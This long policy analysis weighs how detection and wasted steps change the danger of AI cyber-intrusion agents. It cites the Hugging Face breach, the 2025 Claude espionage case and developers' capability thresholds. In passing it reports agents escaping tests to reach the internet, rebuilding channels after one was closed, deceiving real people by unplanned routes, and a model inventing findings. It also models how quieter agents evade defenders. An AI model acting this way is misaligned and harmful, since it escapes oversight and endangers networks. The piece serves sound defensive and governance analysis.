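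OpenAI now says that monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. It already uses such monitoring elsewhere but wasn't running it on these tests. Only a model's operator can monitor it this way.

*AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agents were already probing Hugging Face on May 13. If so, the company missed them for two months. But in OpenAI's timeline, the agents first reached the internet on May 26, so the May 13 date is doubtful.

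### The 2025 espionage campaign

The campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 was a deliberate attack, and people chose the targets. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means three to six, the group succeeded against about 10 to 20% of its targets.

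Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People approved the main steps, but this took them little time. In Anthropic's two worked examples, the agent works for 3 to 10 hours in total while the operator spends 7 to 30 minutes reviewing the results. Because operators spend so little time, a group can tolerate many failures.

Anthropic reports that the agent made thousands of requests at its peak, at several per second, but doesn't give its total number of actions or estimate how many were wasted. It also describes errors that wouldn't show up in a count of steps. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords and keys that didn't work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed, which took time and presumably caused some failed logins on the targets.

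Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. The attackers had convinced Claude that they were doing legitimate security testing, but the length and persistence of their activity eventually exposed them. This volume of activity alerted the company supplying the model, which was monitoring requests to Claude, including ones that left no trace on a target's network. Anthropic's report doesn't mention any target raising the alarm first.

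Detection stopped the group's use of Claude, as Anthropic banned accounts and notified affected organisations over the next ten days. But the intruders may have kept their access to the victims' networks. Anthropic found signs that the group had already handed that access to other teams for longer-term use, and closing a Claude account does not remove an intruder from a victim's network.

### Ordinary attacks with the same weaknesses

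Few attackers have the resources of a state or a leading AI developer. The NCSC's November 2026 account of fast, cheap and noisy AI attack frameworks covers a wider range of attackers. Martin reports that the agency also found that AI made attackers more persistent, but said it gave them no capability they couldn't already get. The agency named Artex as the framework drawing the most attention. Artex was reportedly used to compromise the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use it.

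The argument from success and cost assumes that agents are fast, cheap and persistent. The frameworks are noisy, which supports the first step of the opposing argument, but they have sometimes got in anyway. For organisations that haven't fixed known weaknesses, the account therefore supports the view that waste hardly matters.

The NCSC also said that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. This supports hardening as a defense, as did the experiments on the company and military networks. Even technology companies evidently find it difficult to fix familiar weaknesses. Hugging Face wrote that a capable human could have found and exploited the same flaws in its systems, including overly broad access and credentials that stayed valid for too long.

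The reassurance applies to the tools attackers were using up to November. A week later, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warned that progress in the leading models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

### Why public cases can't give a detection rate

These cases are public because somebody noticed them. If ten intrusions by AI agents become public in a year, there may have been only ten, or there may have been a thousand.

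Noisy attackers are also overrepresented among known cases. Suppose half of all agents are noisy and defenders notice 80% of their intrusions, while the other half are quiet and defenders notice 10%. Noisy agents would then account for 89% of the known cases, and anyone studying those cases would conclude that agents are nearly always noisy.

Attacks that defenders block within minutes rarely make the news either. Suppose that, out of 1,000 attempts, defenders stop 900 at once, never notice 90 and discover ten after the damage is done. The public record would then contain only the ten late detections. Detection came late at Hugging Face and in the espionage campaign, but public cases would tend to involve late detection whichever side is right about wasted steps.

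The evidence about waste is also selective. Hugging Face could reconstruct 17,600 actions largely because it recovered the agents' own logs from a machine they had used as a base. A more careful intruder would have left fewer records. Model providers also have incomplete evidence. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, and that sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers for that reason.

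The Hugging Face breach shows that an agent can waste most of its actions and still succeed against a company with a security team, though one case can't show how often this would happen. The breach would probably have come to light even if Hugging Face hadn't noticed it, because OpenAI found the company's stolen credentials during its own investigation. Most other known cases depended more on the victim noticing.

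Researchers could estimate a detection rate from attackers' records by listing every network the attackers entered and asking which owners had noticed. Red teams keep such records, and a developer whose agents escape may have them too. OpenAI has identified other organisations whose exposed credentials its agents used in the attack. One incident would involve too few networks for a reliable rate, but the sample wouldn't be limited to intrusions that the victims had noticed.

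## When the number of steps changes the outcome

An agent that defenders nearly always catch may still be dangerous if it can attack thousands of companies and only a few of those attacks need to succeed. Whether its wasted steps matter depends on the kind of attack, and combining the formulas from the two arguments shows how.

The argument from success and cost prices a compromise at c/p. The argument from noise gives an agent a chance of (1 − h)^n of taking n noticeable actions without detection. If p₀ is the agent's success rate when nobody is watching, and detection always ends the run, then

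chance of success = p₀ × (1 − h)^n

cost per compromise = c / (p₀ × (1 − h)^n)

The table prices two agents that differ only in how many noticeable actions they take.

| h | Cost per compromise, 20 actions | Cost per compromise, 100 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $168 | $168 |
| 0.1% | $171 | $186 |
| 1% | $205 | about $460 |
| 2% | $252 | about $1,270 |
| 5% | $469 | about $28,000 |

The $168 per run and the p₀ of 1 come from GPT-6.2 Astra's results on AISI's Zero Energy range. The values of h and the assumption that runs are independent are illustrative. An agent that took a fifth as many actions would probably also cost less per run, but giving both agents the same price isolates the effect of noise.

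The $28,000 estimate is probably too high, because it includes the full cost of runs that defenders cut short. At h = 5%, the 100-action agent's average run ends after about 20 actions. If every action costs the same and the attacker stops paying once detected, a compromise costs about $5,600.

A criminal might accept either price, depending on what a compromise is worth. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) calculates an attacker's expected profit from the cost of an attack, c, the benefit of a successful one, b, and the probability that the defender detects and blocks it. An attack is profitable only if that probability is below 1 − c/b. If a run costs $168, defenders would have to block 96.6% of attacks to make attacking unprofitable when a compromise is worth $5,000 to the attacker, and 99.7% when it is worth $50,000.

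At h = 5%, defenders stop the 100-action agent 99.4% of the time. The attack is still profitable on average against the $50,000 networks, but not against the $5,000 ones. The agent can take up to 66 noticeable actions before it loses money on a $5,000 network, and up to 111 on a $50,000 network. A prize ten times larger allows only 45 more actions because each one multiplies the agent's chance of success by 0.95.

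### Going back to the same network

An attacker who wants a particular company's designs can't move on to another victim after a failure.

At h = 5%, the 100-action agent has about a 0.6% chance of succeeding in one attempt. If a hundred attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 45%, and the attacker would pay at most $16,800. But if the first detection permanently closes the route, the chance stays near 0.6% no matter how much the attacker is willing to spend.

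Defenders who have caught an intruder once will probably watch more closely, so the next table includes an intermediate case in which every detection doubles h for the following attempt. The table shows the chance that at least one of up to 100 attempts succeeds.

| After each detection | h starts at 1%: 20 actions | h starts at 1%: 100 actions | h starts at 5%: 20 actions | h starts at 5%: 100 actions |
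|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 45% |
| h doubles | 97% | 46% | 44% | 0.6% |
| The route closes | 82% | 37% | 36% | 0.6% |

If detections don't affect later attempts, persistence can make up for a lot of waste, and at h = 1% it removes the difference between the two agents. If detections do affect later attempts, the wasteful agent falls far behind, and more money doesn't help it catch up.

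Two people could therefore agree on every number in the model and still disagree about how dangerous the agent is. One might be thinking of criminals who can choose among thousands of similar companies, and the other of a single company that changes its defences after each failed attack.

Outcomes after detection have varied. On the military network, the attacker failed to get back in after the defender shut it out. But OpenAI's agents replaced their message board within days of losing it, because OpenAI had closed one route and left others open.

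Spare routes help an efficient agent more in absolute terms. Suppose a network has five separate routes to the goal, h is 5%, and a detection closes only the route where it occurs. The 20-action agent eventually succeeds 89% of the time, and the 100-action agent 3%.

### Mass attacks and targeted attacks

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) examines the economics of choosing between many victims and a few. It tries to explain why most internet users escape harm even when they neglect basic precautions, and it distinguishes two kinds of attack by how their costs grow.

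A scalable attack costs little more when the attacker doubles the number of victims. Sending 10 million phishing emails instead of 5 million adds almost nothing to the bill once the infrastructure is in place, as Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* explains. A targeted attack takes effort for each victim, so twice as many victims cost twice as much. In either case,

reward = number of people attacked × share of attacks that succeed × average value of a success

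Herley's example is a spam campaign of 350 million emails that brought in about $2,800. A targeted attacker who spent an hour on each victim, at the minimum wage, could reach only 386 people for $2,800. That is about 900,000 times fewer, so to earn as much she would need a higher success rate, more valuable victims, or both. Personal detail alone would not be enough, because in one experiment that Herley cites it raised the success rate of phishing emails only 4.5 times, from 16% to 72%.

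The targeted attacker therefore needs victims who are worth far more than average, and a way to identify them. Such victims are rare. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* gives the example that fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth. Most people are safe from targeted attacks because they aren't worth the effort.

By Herley's definition, AI intrusion agents make targeted attacks, even when their operators don't care whom they hit, because the cost rises in proportion to the number of targets. Attacking one network costs $168, or about 23 hours of work at the wage in Herley's example, and attacking a thousand costs about $168,000. But an operator with that much money could attack all thousand on the same night, whereas a human attacker would need years.

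In Herley's formula, path efficiency affects the share of attacks that succeed. Cutting a path from 100 noticeable actions to 20 multiplies that share by about 60 when h = 5%, but by only 2.2 when h = 1%. On well-monitored networks, cutting the path this much would raise the success rate far more than personal detail did in the phishing experiment.

A low success rate also forces an attacker to choose victims more carefully. In a later paper, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley argued that attackers can't easily see which targets will be profitable, and that the cost of attacking the wrong ones can use up all the gains. If one target in 10,000 is profitable and an attacker needs one success in every 20 attacks, the attacker must find a visible feature that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest.

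The same reasoning applies to the two agents. Suppose some companies are worth $50,000 to an attacker, the rest are worth nothing, and h is 5% at every company. The operator of the 100-action agent profits only if at least 57% of the companies attacked are valuable, while the operator of the 20-action agent needs just under 1%. An operator who knows almost nothing about the victims can therefore make money with an efficient agent.

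#### Breadth and depth together

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argued in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that language models would end the choice attackers had almost always faced between attacking widely and attacking in depth. A model can examine each victim's files and work out what that person would pay most to protect. In an archive of emails from 150 employees of the energy company Enron, a model found over 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional tool. It also found evidence of an executive's affair, which a criminal could use for blackmail. Searching the archive cost $60 to $100 with a model and $1.50 with the conventional tool.

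*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) similarly predicts that agents will lower the cost of tailoring an attack to each victim. If so, many more companies and people would be worth a targeted attack, which would weaken the protection that Herley described.

Carlini and colleagues also wrote that if 10% of attempts fail because the model imagined a vulnerability, the attacker loses only 10% of the value. This is reasonable for a criminal with many potential victims, the only kind of attacker their analysis covers, but it assumes that a failure has no other effects. At h = 5%, more than 99% of the wasteful agent's attempts fail, and each detection may also warn the next victim. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) argues more generally that a mass attack has to be profitable on average, and that many attacks that would work on one person cannot meet this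 requirement.

Turning access into money is another obstacle. Herley observed that bank fraud was limited less by the supply of stolen passwords than by the supply of "money mules", people who pass stolen money on in a form that banks can't reverse. Language models may help attackers find more valuable material, but extortion gangs can still handle only so many victims at once. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* repeats a Reuters account of an American company that tried to meet its attackers' demands and was told to "wait patiently" until they had capacity.

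If collecting payments is a gang's bottleneck, cheaper break-ins won't add much to its income. The gang would have little reason to pay for a more efficient agent unless that agent could reach richer victims. We can't tell from one gang's reply how common such a backlog is.

### Stealing once and staying for months

In the model so far, the attack ends when the attacker reaches the goal. This fits a thief who copies a database, or an extortionist who is about to announce the break-in anyway. They only have to reach the goal once before the defenders stop them, no matter how many alerts they set off on the way.

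A spy who wants to read a company's email for months gains little from moving faster than defenders can respond. An alert read after a week comes too late to stop a theft, but it can still lead defenders to cut off the spy's access. Wasted steps leave events in the logs, where investigators may find them long after the break-in.

Suppose each noticeable action has a 1% chance of leading to detection in time to stop a theft, and a 2% chance of leading to detection at any time, including later. The 20-action agent completes the theft 82% of the time, and its break-in stays hidden 67% of the time. For the 100-action agent, the figures are 37% and 13%. The 20-action agent is about twice as likely to complete the theft, but its break-in is about five times as likely to stay hidden.

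The spy also has to avoid detection after breaking in. If it has a 0.5% chance of being detected each day, it has a 64% chance of lasting 90 days. When the risk of the break-in is included, the 20-action agent completes 90 days of spying in 43% of attempts and the 100-action agent in 8%. If the daily chance of detection is 2%, these figures fall to 11% and 2%, so even an efficient break-in is of limited use to an agent that can't stay hidden afterwards. Path efficiency doesn't cover this period because it is measured only up to the goal.

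Faster response can reduce what a spy gains even when it doesn't prevent the break-in. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who commits to a level of spending before the attacker reacts. In one comparison, two spending plans led to the same 58% probability of compromise, but the expected time under compromise was 0.58 units under one plan and 0.25 under the plan that set prevention and response spending together. A thief who needs only a moment might do equally well under both plans, while a spy whose haul grows with time would lose more than half the haul under theEDIT plan. In the model, faster repair also gives attackers less reason to invest, which can make compromises less likely.

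Cost deters some spies less than it deters criminals. Herley applied the rule that gains must exceed costs only to attackers who want money. A government might pay $28,000 for access to one rival's network, but no amount of money would help if the first detection closed the only route.

The targets of real campaigns can fall between the two kinds. The group in Anthropic's 2025 espionage case could tolerate failing at many of its chosen organisations, but it couldn't replace them with just any company.

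### A thousand attacks at once

Many simultaneous attacks can overwhelm the people who respond to them. Sygnia, an Israeli company that helps victims after break-ins, reached capacity on October 29, 2026, according to a Reuters story carried in Claims Journal, *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). The calls that brought it to capacity came from an Asian client, an American company hit by ransomware, a cryptocurrency company and several European businesses, according to The News International's *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026).

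After a weekend of AI-enabled attacks, Hogg (2026) had already described a similar shortage in *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge*. But Kobie (2026) found in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that not every security company agreed, so the shortage may not extend to the whole industry.

The people who read alerts are also under pressure. *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) describes defenders facing a flood of attacks, software vulnerabilities and false alarms. A shortage of alert readers affects the two agents differently from a shortage of responders.

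Suppose h falls from 5% to 2.5% because defenders have time to read only half as many alerts. The 20-action agent then succeeds 60% of the time and the 100-action agent 8%. The efficient agent keeps a large advantage because every extra alert gives defenders another chance to notice the intrusion.

Now suppose that defenders read every alert but have enough responders for only half of the intrusions they detect. The 20-action agent then succeeds 68% of the time and the 100-action agent 50%. More alerts don't help a victim who already knows about the intrusion but has no one to stop it. A serious shortage of responders would therefore make path efficiency matter much less.

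Repeating the same noisy attack can backfire, because defenders may learn to recognise it and block it everywhere. Herley noted that an attack on millions of people is hard to miss, so it attracts competing criminals and more effort from defenders.

Suppose an operator attacks 1,000 companies one after another. At first, h, the chance that defenders detect any given action, is 1%. After 50 detections, the defenders share a rule that raises h to 5% at every remaining company. The 100-action agent triggers the rule after about 79 attacks and compromises about 34 companies in total. The 20-action agent triggers it after about 275 attacks and compromises about 485. Without the shared rule, the 100-action agent would have compromised 366 companies and the 20-action agent 818. The rule therefore increases the 20-action agent's advantage from about 2 times as many compromised companies to about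 14 times as many.

Here the companies are interchangeable to the attacker, but a failure at one still spoils later attempts at the others. An operator could avoid this by attacking all 1,000 at once, before anybody could write and distribute the rule. That would also strain responders the most. Noise is a much greater handicap for a patient attacker who works through a list.

Defenders can share a rule only if the attacks have something recognisable in common. That may well be the case when many attackers use the same noisy framework. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* predicts that agents will vary their methods, in which case their attacks may have no recognisable feature in common.

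### Where path length matters

The final table brings together the illustrative results for the two agents. Dollar figures are costs per compromise, and percentages are chances of success.

| Target | Attacker's goal | h | 20 actions | 100 actions | How much path length matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwatched network | Quick theft or extortion | 0% | $168 | $168 | Only through cost and budget |
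| Interchangeable, lightly watched | Quick theft or extortion | 1% | $205 | $460 | Little |
| Interchangeable, well watched | Quick theft or extortion | 5% | $469 | $28,000 | A great deal, unless victims are worth more than the higher price |
| Interchangeable, with defenders who share what they learn | Quick theft or extortion | 1%, then 5% | 485 of 1,000 companies | 34 of 1,000 companies | A great deal, unless the attacks are simultaneous |
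| Any target, with responders for half of detected intrusions | Quick theft or extortion | 5% | 68% | 50% | Little |
| One named target, 100 independent attempts | Quick theft or extortion | 5% | over 99.9% | 45% | Somewhat, because persistence makes up for part of the waste |
| One named target, first detection closes the route | Quick theft or extortion | 5% | 36% | 0.6% | A great deal, unless the agent finishes before the response |
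| Interchangeable | 90 days of spying | 2%, then 0.5% a day | $400 | $2,000 | Somewhat, because the attacker can replace lost victims |
| One named target, first detection closes the route | 90 days of spying | 2%, then 0.5% a day | 43% | 8% | A great deal, as does staying quiet after arrival |

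## What capability thresholds ask about defended targets

A wasteful agent's success can depend on whether anyone is monitoring the target, but most developers' thresholds don't take this into account. They are based on whether a model can attack hardened targets, find unknown software flaws or add to severe harm. A model can therefore be classified at the highest danger level without anyone having tested it against a defender.

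### The wording

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The two ways it names of doing this are "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" and "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

A model can also reach Critical in either of two ways. In the first, a model with tools "can identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" (attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". In the second, it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies" for attacking hardened targets when given only "a high level desired goal".

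In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting this framework. But OpenAI repeated the 2025 definition of Critical almost word for word when it rated Astra in September.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, collected its members' thresholds as of January 2026 in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Anthropic's threshold is the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", for example by "discovering novel zero-day exploit chains", writing complex malware, or "orchestrating extensive hard-to-detect network intrusions". Google DeepMind's threshold is based on uplift, which is help beyond what attackers already have. A model crosses it by giving attackers "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause "additional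 expected harm at severe scale".

| | OpenAI High | OpenAI Critical | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | "Reasonably hardened", in one of two examples | Hardened, in both routes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Cost | Only as a possible bottleneck | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Scale | Yes | "Many" systems, in one route | "Extensive" intrusions, in one example | Scale of harm |
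| Autonomy | Yes | Yes | One option | Not mentioned |
| Stealth | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | One example | Not mentioned |
| Could path efficiency change the verdict? | Yes, if waste prevents attacks from scaling | Only if waste makes the attack fail | Only for the example about intrusions | Yes, if detection greatly reduces expected harm |

Anthropic's is the only one of these thresholds that mentions detection, and a noisy model could still cross it by finding zero-days.

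Google DeepMind's wording most easily allows path efficiency to count, although it mentions neither targets nor stealth. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, and detection lowers the probability. Suppose a successful attack would cause $10 billion of damage. If each noticeable action has a 1% chance of leading to detection, the expected harm per attempt is $8.2 billion for an agent that needs 20 such actions and $3.7 billion for one that needs 100, both of which are severe. With a 5% chance per action, the figures fall to $3.6 billion and $59 million, and the less efficient agent might no longer meet the threshold.

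OpenAI considers cost earlier in its process, when it decides which kinds of risk to track. One test is whether attackers could already have achieved the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021. A large enough fall in cost can therefore make a danger count as new. But neither cyber threshold specifies a cost, so an attack that costs $168 and one that costs $12,500 count equally towards the Critical threshold.

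OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, repeats the definitions of High and Critical as Tiers 2 and 3 and adds examples. The Tier 2 examples include campaigns that are either "long-running stealthy or short-running aggressive". The Tier 3 examples include adapting to hardened defences but not avoiding discovery. As written, a model whose intrusions are easy to detect could meet either tier.

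Other companies' thresholds also describe hardening more clearly than monitoring. Meta asks whether a model can take over a corporate network protected by best practices such as up-to-date software and multi-factor authentication. Another Meta threshold covers whether a model can exploit critical flaws "before defenders can find and patch them". The defenders' task there is to repair software, and they could fail to do so in time without any intruder being in their network.

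### What developers agree on

According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers' thresholds mostly concern whether a model can help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and whether it can carry out a whole attack without human help. Several companies also ask about well-protected targets, but they agree little on what counts as good protection.

The choice of threshold type helps explain why noise gets so little attention. A risk threshold sets an unacceptable combination of likelihood and severity, so applying one would mean accounting for an agent's chance of being caught. Most developers use capability thresholds instead because these are easier to measure. A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, and a model that can break into a network under favourable conditions has demonstrated that capability.

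Developers agree that no single test is likely to settle a verdict. The Forum recommends judging the accumulated evidence, though it says nobody yet knows which combination is enough. It lists five abilities as strong indicators: planning attacks, finding zero-days, writing complex malware, gaining further access inside a system, and attacking a hardened target alone. Staying hidden is not on the list, although in the same report the Forum includes it among the skills a cyber range can test and warns that ranges without defenders may be unrealistic. Developers evidently know about this gap but haven't made closing it a condition for a verdict.

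### Judging a model by the costs it removes

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a different way of judging danger. The researchers derived seven typical attack chains from more than 12,000 real cases in which people had tried to use AI in cyberattacks, then looked for the stages that take attackers the most time, money or skill. Under this approach, AI adds most to the danger when it greatly reduces the time, money or skill needed for one of those stages.

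For instance, suppose an attack costs a human team $100,000, of which $10,000 goes on scanning, $60,000 on finding a usable flaw and $30,000 on moving through the network unseen. A model that does the scanning for free saves the team 10%, while one that finds the flaw for free saves 60%. A noisy agent might do both, but the team would still have to spend the $30,000 on skilled people to avoid detection. On an unmonitored network, the team could skip that expense, so the same agent would remove nearly the whole cost of the attack.

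The approach can therefore be compatible with both sides of the dispute about wasted steps. Detection matters when avoiding it is one of the resource-intensive stages of an attack, which depends on the target. The Google DeepMind researchers also noted that existing tests of AI did not adequately cover how attackers hide and keep their access.

The Frontier Model Forum now recommends similar "bottleneck assessments", which test whether a model does the difficult parts of an attack much better than other available tools. As of January 2026, Google DeepMind's threshold doesn't specify attack stages or costs, but an evaluator could still use attack costs to estimate the uplift it refers to.

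### Why Astra is rated Critical

OpenAI decided on August 7, 2026 that Astra might be Critical, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had confirmed the rating by September 1. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence, which mostly concerned finding and exploiting software flaws.

In one test, ExploitBench, a model must turn 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine, into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the score may be inflated because Astra may have learned about these flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. On that version, Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol,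 used far fewer tokens, and found two previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI's experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. It broke out of the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer underneath, and it went from an ordinary account to full control of the operating system.

This is strong but incomplete evidence for the first route to Critical, because the definition requires success against "many" critical systems and the published examples cover only a few. OpenAI had to generalise from them, which seems reasonable given how quickly the model found new flaws.

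Path efficiency matters little for that route. A model can search for a flaw on its own copy of the software, where a thousand failed attempts leave no trace on a victim's network. Defenders may notice when somebody later uses the exploit, but by then the model has shown the ability that the threshold describes.

Irregular, OpenAI's outside tester, was more reserved. It gave Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest group. Irregular found that Astra's abilities did not extend to "fully hardened" targets. This is consistent with a Critical rating only if "hardened" in OpenAI's definition means something less demanding than "fully hardened".

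AISI published its Zero Energy result on December 1, three months after OpenAI first rated Astra Critical, so the result couldn't have caused the rating. According to Thesis9, AISI said the result supported the rating because it met the second route, a new attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal. By December 1, OpenAI had also rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical, including the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, which AISI did not test on the range.

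Most of that definition fits the test well. The models received only a goal and found attack paths that AISI had not placed, which supports the word "novel". The network was hardened, and AISI had designed it with help from the NCSC. "End-to-end" is more doubtful, because the setup error gave the models the equivalent of a foothold.

The definition doesn't require anyone to respond to the attack, so AISI could satisfy it without testing a defended network. Thesis9 notes that the result can't show whether the models would avoid detection, keep their access or do real damage on a live network. The evidence supports a "Critical" rating as OpenAI defines it, but not the stronger claim that Astra can beat a hardened network with a competent security team.

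AISI seems to treat hardening and monitoring as different properties. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that, after testing Mythos Preview, AISI promised future ranges that would be both hardened and defended. Some security specialists might count monitoring as part of hardening, in which case Zero Energy was only partly hardened.

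Astra could have kept its Critical rating even if responders had stopped it in every run. Either route is enough for that rating, and OpenAI's evidence from browsers and operating systems doesn't depend on what happens inside a company network.

### The cost of each mistake

A developer that considers a capable model less dangerous because it is noisy may wrongly judge it safe to release with weak safeguards. The developer may then discover that attackers can use the model well enough to succeed, either because their targets have no defenders or because they have found a way to make it quieter.

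The noise might also disappear in the next release, since some inefficiency has already gone quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and its median run on Zero Energy took almost two thirds less time, so a verdict that relied on the older model's slowness would soon have been out of date.

But speed and stealth don't necessarily improve together. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, average success in Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios rose from 27% to 59%, while success in evasion barely changed. This is some evidence that noise is harder to remove than wasted time, but it comes from one pair of models and a suite of 22 short challenges covering three subjects. The next release could easily show a different pattern.

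If a model is wrongly judged safe, the developer can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. The mistake is therefore much more serious for an open model.

The opposite mistake is to restrict a model that defenders would nearly always have stopped. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and at first let only a small group of testers use its advanced cybersecurity abilities. It warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive work. A ChatGPT user can review a paused action and continue, but a task running through OpenAI's API stops. OpenAI estimates that its internal monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it monitors. Not all of these burdens result from the Critical rating, because the Hugging Face breach would have led to tighter controls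 anyway.

Restrictions can also weaken security. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders have a brief advantage and need advanced AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same abilities. OpenAI sells such models, so it benefits if governments accept this argument, but the argument is still plausible because software makers can use the same skills as attackers to find flaws in their products.

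The two mistakes can be compared with a simple rule. Let L be the cost of a severe harm and R the direct cost of the restrictions. Releasing the model without restrictions raises the probability of the harm by a, while restricting it raises that probability by d because defenders work more slowly. The restrictions are worthwhile if

a × L > R + d × L

or, equivalently, if a − d > R / L.

OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, so take L as $200 billion. If R is $1 billion and d is 0.3%, the restrictions are worthwhile if a is above 0.8%.

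| Effect of detection | a | a − d | Are the restrictions worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 1.7% | Yes |
| Halves the added risk | 1% | 0.7% | Yes |
| Cuts the added risk to a tenth | 0.2% | −0.1% | No, they add to the danger |

These figures are invented, but they show that the disagreement is over whether detection removes most of the added risk. Noise is a good reason to relax the restrictions only if it does. If a developer can't tell whether a is 2% or 0.2%, it should keep the restrictions as long as it thinks the chance of 2% is above one in three, because the possible harm is so much larger than the cost of the restrictions.

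OpenAI's rules are already close to this. In its governance framework, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. It also treats a one-time measurement of a model's abilities as a minimum. Under rules like these, a developer would need good evidence that defenders stop the agent before treating the agent's noise as a reason to consider the model less dangerous.

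However, ignoring detection can be the less cautious choice. Suppose model X always succeeds on an unwatched network but needs 100 noticeable actions, while model Y succeeds 60% of the time with 20. If each action has a 5% chance of leading to detection, X succeeds on a defended network in about 0.6% of attempts and Y in about 22%. In a test without responders, X would appear more dangerous and Y might fall below the threshold, which could lead the developer to wrongly treat Y as safe.

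A single top tier also hides differences between the models in it. If X had a quieter successor that always succeeded with 20 noticeable actions, it would succeed in about 36% of attempts on the same defended network, roughly 60 times as often as X. Both could be Critical, and OpenAI has no higher level to separate them. A company deciding how much to spend on monitoring would want to know which one it faced.

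A developer could keep a noisy model's Critical rating and still use evidence about detection to decide who gets access to the model. OpenAI already varies access by user, and is expanding Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to approved defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. If defenders reliably caught the model's attacks, OpenAI could give more defenders access sooner without changing the rating.

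## Which path measurements belong in a threshold verdict

An evaluator with a full log of an agent's run can calculate many things from it, and most of them shouldn't affect whether a developer restricts the model. A path measurement deserves weight in a threshold verdict if it passes three tests:

1. It predicts success against defended targets better than success and cost on undefended targets do.
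2. Telling the agent to avoid detection doesn't change it much.
3. An evaluator can calculate it without knowing every route to the goal.

Evaluators already record success and cost, so a path measurement has to add information that those two don't provide. An attacker can simply tell an agent to avoid detection, so a reassuring result is weak evidence if it depends on no one giving that instruction. Strong agents also find routes that their evaluators didn't plan.

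### Routes nobody planned

The path-length ratio, which is path efficiency counted in steps, fails the test about unknown routes. Suppose an evaluator plans a 32-step route and an agent reaches the goal in 12 steps by a route nobody thought of. The ratio is 32/12, or 2.67, although path efficiency isn't supposed to exceed 1. The SPL formula from robotics caps the score at 1, so this agent would score the same as one that followed the 32-step plan. If the evaluator adopts the 12-step route as the new reference, the agent that followed the plan drops from 1 to 0.375 even though it did nothing differently. The evaluator would also have to rescore every model tested earlier.

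This problem already affects the hardest tests. AISI built no route into Zero Energy, so an agent's path there cannot be divided by a planned one. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, agents in another AISI test used routes that the operators had not intended, and some of these involved trying to deceive real people. A map of the machines on a range would not have included those people.

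Software can map attack paths automatically, but it misses things too. In *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026), the generated attack graphs contained all of a target's vulnerabilities in only 51.9% of cases. On average, 83.9% of a graph's paths were irrelevant to the known solution. The researchers warn against cutting the graphs down to that solution, because agents might then miss other working attacks.

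### A shortest path that hardly moved

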